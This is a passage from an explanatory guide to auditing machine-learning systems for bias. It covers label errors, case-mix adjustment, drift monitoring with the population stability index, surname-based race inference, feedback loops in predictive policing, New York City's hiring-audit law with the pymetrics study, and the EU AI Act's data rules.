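If neither is possible, a *sensitivity analysis* can show how wrong the labels would have to be to change the conclusion. Let d be the share of ill women whom doctors diagnosed, m the model's true positive rate among them, and t its rate among the undiagnosed. Then

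real true positive rate = d × m + (1 − d) × t.

In the example, m is 100%. If the model finds none of the undiagnosed women, t is 0 and the real rate equals d. The model then works worse for women than for men, whose rate is 90%, if doctors miss more than 10% of ill women. If other evidence suggests that doctors miss about 20%, the auditor shouldn't accept the apparent advantage for women.

### Why unequal scores can be fair and equal scores unfair

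Even with large groups and correct labels, a gap in scores doesn't always mean that a model treats a group unfairly. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue that the best possible model will usually score differently across groups, because the groups differ in their *case mix*, the kinds of cases they contain.

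Suppose a blood test is the only information available about a disease. In both groups, 80% of people with a high reading are ill, and 10% of people with a low reading are ill. The model flags everyone with a high reading.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High readings | 500 | 100 |
| Low readings | 500 | 900 |
| Ill people | 450 | 170 |
| Ill people flagged | 400 | 80 |
| True positive rate | 89% | 47% |

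The model treats people with the same reading identically, and nobody could predict their illness better from this test. The 42-point gap arises because more of group B's ill people have low readings.

Equal scores can hide unfairness in the same way. If a fault made the model miss 47% of the high readings in group A, that group's true positive rate would fall to 47%, the same as group B's. But people in group A would be less likely to get help than people in group B with the same reading.

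Pfohl and colleagues propose adding a controlled comparison to the usual scores. The auditor reweights the whole population so that its case mix matches the group's, then compares the reweighted score with the group's own. In the example, the true positive rate for both groups together is 77%. When the auditor reweights them so that 10% of people have high readings, as in group B, the rate falls to 47%. Group B's own rate is also 47%, so case mix explains the whole gap.

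The right variable to match depends on how the groups differ:

- Matching on features, such as the blood reading, tests whether people with the same features have the same outcomes in each group.
- Matching on the label suits a disease that is more common in one group but looks the same in both.
- Matching on the model's score tests whether a given score means the same risk in each group.

The researchers tried this on census records from California, comparing racial and ethnic groups. For a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, differences in features explained much of the gap in scores. Such differences generally didn't explain the gaps for a model that predicted who had public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to that model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group.

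Matching on features has a serious limitation, which the researchers acknowledge. A poor model that ignores group membership can pass this check as easily as the best possible one. If developers had too few records from group B to learn what its typical readings mean, the model's errors could be mistaken for an effect of case mix.

A gap can do harm even when it can be explained. The model still misses 90 of group B's 170 ill people. The explanation is useful mainly because it shows that retraining on the same blood test won't help them, but a test that detects their illness better might.

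Reweighting is also unreliable when people from each group enter the data for different reasons. In one of the simulations, people with the positive outcome had a 50% chance of entering the data if they were in one group and 25% if they were in the other. Everyone else had an 80% chance. A true risk of 50% would then look like 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A model could match these records perfectly and still underestimate the risk for both groups, especially the second. Because the test data would contain the same error, an auditor would have to know how people came to be in the records to discover it.

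## Checking the data a deployed model receives

A model's users can change after launch, for example when a lender's phone app attracts people who have never had a credit card. If the development sample left these people out, the model may now have a representation bias that did not matter at launch. The old test set left them out too, so repeating the original test would not reveal it.

The model's decisions can also reproduce old patterns in the data used to retrain it. In the invented table of 150 loan applicants, a third were women, but the lender approved 60 men and only 21 women. Women would therefore provide 26% of the new repayment records, so a model retrained on those records would have less data about women than their share of applications suggests.

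### Setting up a monitor

A developer first chooses the groups to follow and a baseline, such as the results at launch, and decides how large a change from the baseline should trigger an alert. The system then logs each input, the model's output and, if possible, the person's group. The developer divides the log into periods and calculates the same scores for each one.

Amazon's SageMaker Clarify software does much of this. Customers choose a measure, its allowed range and how often to check it, according to AWS's *Bias drift for models in production*. One available measure, DPPL, is the demographic parity gap. In AWS's example, the allowed range is −0.1 to 0.1, and the software recalculates the gap every two days from the latest two days of data.

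A two-day window may include only a few people, so Clarify also calculates a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the data at random. It raises an alert only if the whole interval is outside the allowed range. Suppose 300 men and 100 women apply in two days, and the lender approves 60% of the men and 42% of the women. The gap is 18 points, but its 95% interval runs from about 7 to 29. Since part of that interval is below the 10-point limit, Clarify doesn't raise an alert. If applications and approvals continued at the same rates, an eight-day window would narrow the interval to about 12 to 24, and Clarify would raise an alert.

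This rule prevents many false alarms, but it could also let a lender treat a small group badly for months without triggering an alert. Also checking a longer window, such as the last three months, would reduce that risk.

*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, by Tan, Donini and Kenthapadi, describes the wider service, which also checks for changes in the inputs, in how they relate to outcomes, and in how much each feature contributes to the predictions. Amazon closed the service to new customers on July 30, 2026, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis*. Existing customers can keep using it, but Amazon plans no new features. Other developers can calculate a gap in selection rates with a few lines of code.

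After an alert, someone has to find out what changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit, every applicant has an extra enquiry on file and may look riskier, although nobody's risk has changed. Checking only the average prediction can miss real changes, because one may raise the average while another lowers it.

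Chatbots are harder to monitor by group because they produce text instead of approvals, and many users never mention their race or age. A developer could compare complaints or refused requests by language or country, but these only roughly indicate a user's group. Paired-prompt tests, such as the one that compared two dialects of English, don't require information about real users, so a developer can repeat them whenever the model changes. But the tests can't show which groups use the chatbot or what those groups ask it.

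### The population stability index

Banks commonly use the *population stability index* (PSI) to measure how much their customers have changed. If q is a group's share of the training data and p is its share of the live inputs, then

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q), summed over the groups.

Suppose a group rises from 20% of the training data to 35% of the live inputs, so everyone else falls from 80% to 65%. The index is

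(0.35 − 0.20) × ln(0.35/0.20) + (0.65 − 0.80) × ln(0.65/0.80) = 0.084 + 0.031 = 0.115.

This equals the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions. A fall from 35% to 20% would give the same result, so a developer should report the shares as well.

By the usual rule, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, one from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher one may mean the model needs rebuilding. The lender should therefore investigate a PSI of 0.115. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) traced these cut-offs to Lewis's 1994 work on credit scoring and found nothing that ties them to a particular size of change or to sampling error. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for medical AI, uses 0.2 instead of 0.25 as its upper cut-off.

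Potgieter's team simulated samples from a population with ten equal-sized categories. The index reached 0.25 in 24% of samples of 50 people, even though the population had not changed, but almost never did in samples of 500. The researchers also argue that real changes go undetected in larger samples under the rule, because an index of 0.25 was very rare when the true value was 0.1. That criticism is weaker, since a true value of 0.1 is a reason to investigate under the rule, not to build a new model.

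They propose that banks choose the largest change they would tolerate in any category, such as five percentage points. The cut-off then depends on that choice, the sample size and the number of categories. This is a better basis for an alert because bank staff can much more easily discuss whether a five-point change matters than whether a value of 0.25 does.

Small groups barely affect the PSI, which is a more serious weakness for detecting bias. If a group falls from 4% of the training data to 1% of applicants, the index is only 0.04, although three-quarters of the group's expected applicants are missing. If the group disappears completely, the formula requires the logarithm of zero. Potgieter's team gives a version that skips empty categories, so the index is just 0.003 when a group that was 5% of the training data disappears.

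### When the training data are the wrong baseline

Comparing applicants with the training data using the PSI can't reveal a skew that both share. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a lender's training data and 20% of its applicants, but 35% of the people who could apply. The index is zero for that comparison, but 0.115 when the lender compares applicants with the people who could apply. The group may have stayed away because the lender has no branches nearby or has a reputation for refusing people like them.

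Galdon Clavell and colleagues tried such an outside comparison on three hiring tools, using public audit reports and without needing the training data, which the companies had not released. Among the candidates one tool, RippleMatch, assessed, about 61% were Asian and 15% were White, compared with 7% and 55% of the US population aged 16 and over. Asian people were also about 60% of the candidates who received a positive result, so comparing those candidates with everyone assessed would not have revealed the difference from the population.

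The baseline is rough, because the reports did not show where the candidates lived. Asian people make up 16% of the population aged 16 and over in New York City, whose law required the audits. The tool may also have advertised jobs that attract a particular group. The comparison therefore gives the company a reason to ask which groups aren't applying, but no evidence that its tool rejects them unfairly.

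### Inferring race from a surname and an address

Monitoring by group is difficult when nobody knows which group each person belongs to. American lenders generally can't require applicants to state their race, except for mortgages. Auditors often estimate it with *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which combines census figures on who has a surname with figures on where each racial group lives. For race r, surname s and place g,

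P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)],

where the sum covers every racial group r′.

Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, and that Black people are four times as likely as White people to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The probability that the applicant is Black is then (0.4 × 4) / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1), or 73%. A newer version, BIFSG, also uses first names.

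The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which isn't quite true because relatives who share a surname often live near each other. The census table also lacks the surnames of about 10% of people, according to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026), so their surnames provide no information. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) explains that when a woman takes the surname of a husband of a different race, it indicates his race instead of hers. The method may be impossible to use outside the United States, because few places have the necessary tables of names by race, according to *$\ell$BISG* (2026).

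Even fairly accurate guesses about which group people belong to can badly distort the measured gap between groups. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two neighbourhoods of 100 loan applicants each. The richer one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has the reverse. An auditor who knows only the addresses labels everyone in the richer neighbourhood as A and everyone in the poorer one as B, which is right for 70% of people.

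If the lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B. But the auditor's labels give 100% and 0%, so the measured gap is 100 points rather than 40. The auditor can instead use the probabilities directly, counting each person in the richer neighbourhood as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B. This gives the correct gap of 40 points, but only because the lender treated neighbours from the two groups equally.

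The next table compares the two methods under three lending policies. The first two are Chen's examples. In the third, which is invented, the lender approves 100% of A and 80% of B in the richer neighbourhood, and 20% of A and none of B in the poorer one.

| How the lender treats neighbours | True gap | Gap using one label per person | Gap using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
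| Favours B | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Favours A | 52 points | 88 points | 35 points |

In the third row, using probabilities understates the gap by about a third, because it assigns neighbours the same approval rate whatever their group. An auditor would therefore underestimate how much a lender favours one group over neighbours from another group.

Chen's team tested race estimation on about 17 million mortgage applications in which people had reported their race. They estimated race from location alone because the public data had no names. Assigning each applicant a single race exaggerated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while using the probability of each race understated them. The result also depended on how probable a race had to be before the team assigned it to an applicant. Raising that threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applications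 without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

Adding names doesn't remove the problem. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used BIFSG to infer the race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. BIFSG labelled about a third of the Black voters as White. The researchers then gave each voter an average car-insurance price for their postcode, age and sex.

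| Extra monthly cost compared with White voters | Reported race | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| Black voters | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic voters | $3.55 | $3.32 |

Mislabelling normally shrinks a gap because it mixes the groups together. The researchers calculated that this alone would have reduced the figure for Black voters to $1.71. The figure rose instead because both the errors and the prices were related to where people lived. This is a severe test of the method, since address strongly affects both the inferred race and the price, but the same problem can arise with loans. *STRATA* (2025) cites research by Greenwald and colleagues in which errors in inferred race changed the measured gaps in small-business lending by up to 43%.

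*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) proves that inferred groups generally aren't enough to determine a gap exactly. An auditor should therefore report the range of gaps that fits the data. The auditor could ask a random sample of customers to volunteer their race, then measure how errors in the inferred groups relate to approval, which could narrow the range. Some uncertainty would remain because some people would decline to answer.

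Another option is to wait for better records, but the results may change in the meantime. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) studied health records in which patients' race was recorded late. The delay changed some measured gaps between groups. Inferred race was not a reliable substitute, because it often made diseases look more common in minority groups than they were.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

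A monitor can compare approval rates immediately, but a lender has to wait to learn who repays. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100 new customers with an average default risk of 5%. The bank expects five defaults over 12 months, so it can't compare the prediction with the result until the year is over. Banks therefore use the PSI as an early check, although a change in the applicants doesn't prove that the predictions have become worse.

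Waiting longer doesn't reveal whether the people the lender refused would have repaid. In the table of 150 applicants, 48 of the 60 approved men would repay, as would 18 of the 21 approved women, so the lender's records would show repayment rates of 80% for men and 86% for women. True positive rates calculated from these records would both be 100%, because everyone with a recorded repayment had been approved. The real true positive rates are 80% for men and 60% for women. The records leave out the 12 women who would have repaid but were refused.

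The lender could estimate the true positive rates for men and women by approving a small random share of the people it would normally refuse. With 15,000 similar applicants, it would refuse 4,000 men and 2,900 women. If it approved 5% of them at random, about 60 of the 200 men and 60 of the 145 women would repay. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 1,200 men and 1,200 women wrongly refused, which the lender could use to calculate the rates.

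This would leave the lender with about 225 bad loans, and some of those borrowers would be worse off for having defaulted. The method is much harder to justify when a wrong decision could endanger someone, such as a judge's decision to release a prisoner. In such cases, an auditor may have to use a sensitivity analysis instead.

### Police patrols and the records they create

Predictive policing shows how a model's predictions can distort its next dataset. Police use records of past crimes to predict where crime will happen, then send more officers there. Those officers find more crimes, which become part of the data for the next prediction.

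Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this in 2016 by running the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program, on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. They also estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city from a national health survey. Whitcher reports in *Quantifying Injustice* that drug use was similar across racial groups, but some neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as others. The algorithm would have sent police back to those neighbourhoods, targeting Black people at about twice the rate of White people. When the researchers assumed that officers would find additional crimes wherever they went, the algorithm predicted still more crime in the same places.

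*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the process with an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for an area, and each day police draw a ball to decide where to send their one officer. They put the ball back, and if the officer finds a crime, they add another of the same colour.

Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B. With patrols split equally, B accounts for 52.4% of the crimes found, which is its correct share. The new records then increase B's share of the patrols.

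| B's share of patrols | B's share of newly found crimes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

B's share of the new records is always larger than its share of current patrols, so in the long run B gets all the patrols. If crime is equally common in both areas, the split of patrols depends on chance and on the records police started with, and more data doesn't correct it.

Ensign's team also ran the model on two areas of Oakland, where the correct split would send 56.7% of patrols to the first. Using only crimes that police discovered, the model eventually sent every patrol to that area. Adding crimes reported by residents reduces the problem, because people can report crimes even when no officer is present. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the team's formula gives the first area a long-run share of about 60%. But this assumes that residents of both areas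 report crime equally reliably.

The proposed repair is to discard a larger share of the records from places that police visit more often. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% go to area B, then 90% of the records of crimes police discover in A are discarded, and 10% of those from B. When crime is equally common in both areas, both then contribute equal numbers of records. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, this kept the patrols close to the correct split on average, although the results varied considerably from day to day.

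These studies show what can happen, but they don't measure outcomes in a real city. The Markup (2021) points out that Lum and Isaac did not use PredPol's own predictions. PredPol's founders later reported that, in Los Angeles, arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but both could have relied on the same skewed records.

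Another objection is that PredPol did not predict drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the human-rights research group HRDAG, Lum replies that drug crime was useful because health surveys provided a measure of drug use independent of the police. The survey shows only imperfectly where the crimes happen, because some people use drugs away from home. But the feedback doesn't depend on that estimate, since sending more officers to one area can skew even records that were accurate at the start.

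The repair depends more on accurate records, because it corrects for how often officers visit an area but not for what they do there. If officers ignore drug use in one neighbourhood and make arrests for it in another, the corrected records will still be wrong.

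## Bias audits under law and in practice

A lender that calculates an impact ratio in private can try another metric if it dislikes the result. An audit makes this harder by also settling which system and groups to examine, who does the work, what they can see, what result is good enough and who can read the findings.

Access alone can change what an audit finds. Buolamwini and Gebru could only submit photographs and record the answers, so they couldn't explain the errors they found. Obermeyer's team had much fuller access to the health algorithm and could trace its problem to the label. The choice of standard can also change an audit's result. The invented loan model would pass an audit that tolerated a ten-point gap in accuracy but fail one that used the four-fifths rule.

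For hiring software, New York City requires an outside auditor and a public result but sets no pass mark. The European Union sets requirements for the software's data, but most companies will check their own compliance and show the evidence only to authorities.

### New York City's yearly audit of hiring tools

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. The law covers software that scores or sorts candidates for a job or promotion and largely replaces the employer's own judgement. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor can't have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, although the employer or vendor normally pays for the audit.

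The auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, a group's rate is the share of its members who score above the median for everyone assessed.

The median can be a misleading cut-off. Suppose a tool scores equal numbers of men and women, and 52% of the men and 48% of the women score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, and that group includes 8% of the men and 2% of the women, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.25, which the required calculation would not show.

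The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing that figure and can keep using the tool, though the figure might be used against the employer in a discrimination case. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, and it doesn't measure how often the tool rejects people who would have done the job well.

Auditors leave applicants of unknown sex or race out of the ratios and report how many there were. City guidance doesn't let them infer missing race data from names or addresses. Auditors can also leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they explain why and publish its size and selection rate. A percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small to score, because it lets an auditor leave out a group of 79,000 in an audit of 4 million applications but requires a ratio for a group of two in an audit of 100.

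### How many employers comply?

New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city handled complaints badly and reviewed compliance inaccurately. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city's agency had found one. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has promised to adopt most of the audit's 13 recommendations.

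Employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so a missing audit doesn't prove a breach. Wright and colleagues, who call this problem "null compliance", checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit (cited in Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*). An outsider can't tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had no software that it covers.

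### Four million applications to one vendor's models

Bommasani's team studied what a pooled audit can hide, using data from pymetrics, a company that built screening models for many employers. The data cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Their agreement allowed pymetrics to remove confidential information before publication but not to veto the findings.

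Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, 58% of a position's applicants received a recommendation. Each position had about 2,400 applications, so employers probably rejected most applicants who weren't recommended without anyone reviewing their applications.

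About 60% of applicants gave no race. Among the rest, with all positions combined, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from White people. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. This agrees with an earlier study by pymetrics, which also combined all positions.

US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately, so the researchers did the same. They tested positions where at least 30 applicants had given their race. They counted a position as having *adverse impact* on a group if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

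| Group | Selection rate, all positions combined | Positions tested | With adverse impact | After correcting for many tests | Share of the group's applications sent to these positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

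The last column uses the corrected counts. Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to the 82 positions with adverse impact on them. If their recommendation rate for each position had matched that of the group with the highest rate, another 11,513 of those applications would have received a recommendation.

The combined total can pass even when one position would fail. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 30 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 White applicants for one position, and 70 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 White applicants for another. The combined rates are 50% for Black applicants and 60% for White applicants, so the ratio is 0.83, although it is only 0.50 for the first position.

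Grouping the positions by occupation also hid most of the gaps. For computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but 16.7% of the individual positions had an adverse impact on them.

Sex alone made little difference, with adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one. Yet 43.8% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Part of the increase from 25.9% comes from the method, because each group is now compared with the highest selection rate among more groups. Black women submitted about 1.6% of all applications, so an auditor in New York who counted people of unknown race in the total could leave them out under the 2% rule.

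### Why did the vendor's own checks miss this?

Pymetrics did more than many vendors by trying to remove adverse impact from each model before use and by giving outsiders data that companies rarely share. In a study that pymetrics funded, external researchers inspected seven of its models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The company's earlier finding on the combined data was also correct.

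Evaluation bias may explain some of the results if the people in those checks differed from later applicants, but Bommasani and colleagues couldn't see enough of the development process to test this. The training examples are another possible cause. A model trained to pick people who resemble current employees can reproduce the results of past hiring, even when its only data on applicants is how they play games.

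The results don't prove that any employer broke the law. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but an employer may be able to defend a test that serves a real business need. The researchers had no independent measure of who would have done the job well, and they didn't know whom the employers hired. Their results may not apply to software that screens résumés.

They expect that the missing race data led them to undercount the problem. They probably did undercount the affected positions and applications, since many positions had too little data to test. For any single position, though, the missing answers could have moved the ratio in either direction.

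### People whom every model rejects

The same data show that some people got no recommendation for any position they applied to, a harm that group ratios can't measure. This happened to 10% of the people who applied to four positions and 4% of the 522 people who applied to ten, or about 21 of the 522. If each decision were independent and had the average rejection rate of 42%, only about one person in 6,000 would be rejected from all ten.

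That rough calculation doesn't account for differences between positions, and people who apply often may choose more selective ones. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the actual rejection rates of the positions people applied to. Whatever the number of applications, people were still rejected from every position they applied to significantly more often than they would be if the decisions were independent.

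In an earlier experiment, researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The same calculation showed that the rejections in that experiment matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison isn't exact, because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and measured calls from employers. But it supports the explanation that relying on one vendor links separate employers' decisions. Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served positions at more than one company.

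Applying more widely would have helped. The researchers ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to positions connected to their original choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

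An audit of one employer's tool can't detect this problem because it doesn't cover what happens to applicants at other employers. The people affected may also have no protected attribute in common.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of data

The AI Act regulates the data used to develop a system instead of requiring a ratio for its decisions. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" uses, which include hiring and credit scoring. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these rules to December 2, 2027, for hiring and lending systems and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

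Even then, the rules won't cover a system that was already on the market unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2, 2030. A private employer could therefore go on for years using an old hiring tool that doesn't meet the new data requirements.

The main data rules are in Article 10 of the EU AI Act. The amended text, published as the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used and, where the system's purpose requires it, take account of the place and setting of use. A hiring tool for Portugal could breach these rules if its developers had tested it only on Germans.

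Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must also state their assumptions about what the data measure and look for gaps in the data. They must check for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps against any they find. The article emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as happened in the simulations of police patrols.

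Article 10 sets no minimum number of records or maximum gap, and it doesn't list the groups to compare. It also doesn't define "representative", so a provider could choose the meaning that suits its data.

Providers of hiring tools will generally assess their own compliance. According to the Omnibus, biometric systems are the only use on the Act's high-risk list that currently requires an outside assessment body. Bodies that enforce equality law can still request a system's documentation through the national regulator, which must obtain it from the company if necessary. This gives them better access than New York's public summaries do, but applicants and journalists won't see the documents.

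### Using sensitive data to look for bias

EU privacy law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on this list, so a provider may find it easier to test for bias against women than against an ethnic minority or disabled people.

Article 10 originally had an exception that let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI. The exception applies before the high-risk duties begin, so companies can use it to prepare. It does not require the newly included companies to look for bias.

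A company can rely on Article 4a only if using the data is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised records, wouldn't work. It has to limit access and reuse, protect people's identities, and record why it needed the data. The company can't let other parties see the data, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends.

Two of these conditions could make auditing harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties covers outside auditors, who might have to rely on the provider to run their calculations. Deleting the data also makes it harder to repeat the test later, when a change in the applicants may have brought the bias back.

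Such limits make sense because leaked or misused records of people's ethnicity or health can do serious harm. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that EU data-protection authorities supported the aim of the Omnibus in January 2026 but raised concerns about wider use of sensitive data. The final law applies the same conditions to everyone. A company that can't meet them could recruit volunteers for a separate test, as Sony did for its benchmark, or submit invented applications that differ only in a name.

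### The unfinished European bias standard

Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 10's general terms into specific steps. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them, and the Commission checks whether they reflect the law. If the Commission then cites a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, regulators will presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls this a "presumption of conformity". Companies don't have to use the standard, but those that don't must show compliance in another way.

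The standard for bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's government, showed it under development in July, along with a standard on dataset quality. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that the first standard to support the Act, on quality management, appeared in the *Official Journal* on October 14, 2026. The bias draft opened for public comment the same month. Companies can read it to prepare, but following it does not yet give them a legal presumption of conformity with the Act.

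According to DIN, Germany's standards body, the draft's scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A company that never specified equal error rates might argue that unequal ones are not unwanted bias. This supports Napolitano's criticism that companies still have considerable power to decide what is fair. But this is only a summary of the scope, not the whole standard, and the Act still requires providers to look for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination, whether or not they consider it unwanted.

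The article *Standardised bias* questions whether the standards bodies can legitimately settle matters of fundamental rights. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how the EU's AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Public comments may come too late to change the first version of the bias standard. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up their AI standards by skipping the final vote when the consultation result is positive and dealing with the comments in the next version. If they do this with the bias standard, companies could spend the first years following a definition of fairness that critics had already objected to.

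### Which biases can each law catch?

The two laws examine different parts of a system's life, so each can miss a bias that the other catches.

| Bias | New York's impact ratios | The AI Act's Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Representation bias | Only if it lowers the group's selection rate | Yes, if the provider checks the right groups |
| Historical bias | Only if it lowers the selection rate of people who applied | Only if the provider recognises accurate data as harmful |
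| Evaluation bias | Not directly, and the audit's own data may have it | Yes, if the test data are compared with the people and setting of use |

New York's audit can detect representation bias by its effects, but not always. A model trained on too few examples from one group might choose among that group's members at random, yet have an impact ratio of 1.0 if it recommends the same share of every group. Article 10 could lead the provider to find the shortage of data before selling the tool.

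An impact ratio is better at exposing historical bias that affects decisions. If a model trained on current employees recommends few Black applicants, the ratio will be low even if the employee records are accurate. A provider could meet Article 10's requirements for accurate and representative data and still fail to recognise that those records reflect past discrimination.

Whether New York's test works in practice depends on how the auditor combines the data. City guidance lets a vendor supply data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the official example appears to pool this data. The pymetrics models would have passed a pooled audit for all four racial groups. The researchers recommend testing each position separately. This would need no new formula, but some positions would have too few applicants for a reliable result.

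Neither a model's training data nor its impact ratio includes people who never had the chance to apply. Napolitano describes a Global Witness investigation that found Facebook showed certain job adverts to men and women at very different rates. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's advert system was discriminatory, and France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion that October. New York's audit covers only people who have applied, so it wouldn't detect this. The AI Act lists targeted job adverts as a high-risk use, but both bodies acted under existing law without waiting for it.

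### Datasheets as evidence

An auditor who has only a finished dataset often can't tell how its creators chose the people in it or wrote the labels. A *datasheet* records this information, along with why they made the dataset, whom it includes, how they collected and cleaned the records, and which uses are suitable. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a document describing each component.

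Annex IV of the AI Act will require a high-risk system's technical documentation to include, where relevant, datasheets that describe where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them. The Omnibus lets smaller companies provide their documentation in a simpler form. That reduces their costs, but it could leave auditors with less detail about systems that affect just as many people.

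A datasheet can help an auditor find each of the three biases. Its description of the sampling may reveal that the dataset excludes an age group. If the datasheet records that the labels came from managers' ratings, the auditor can look for past discrimination in them. Its description of the test data can show that they came from a country other than the one where the system is used. Sony's datasheet for its face benchmark was useful in this way because it identified which groups were under-represented or excluded.

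A dataset's creators usually write its datasheet, so an auditor shouldn't treat it as proof. If the datasheet says that 20% of a lender's records are from people over 65, the auditor can check by counting the records or verifying the ages in a random sample. Checking that managers' ratings were fair is much harder, because an accurate description of how the ratings were given won't reveal prejudice that the managers concealed or didn't recognise.

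A datasheet can go out of date. If a lender adds records every month, the original datasheet may describe a different group of borrowers from the one in the latest training data. Auditors therefore need a dated datasheet for each dataset used to train or test a model, along with a note of what changed.

### Can an audit approve the wrong objective?

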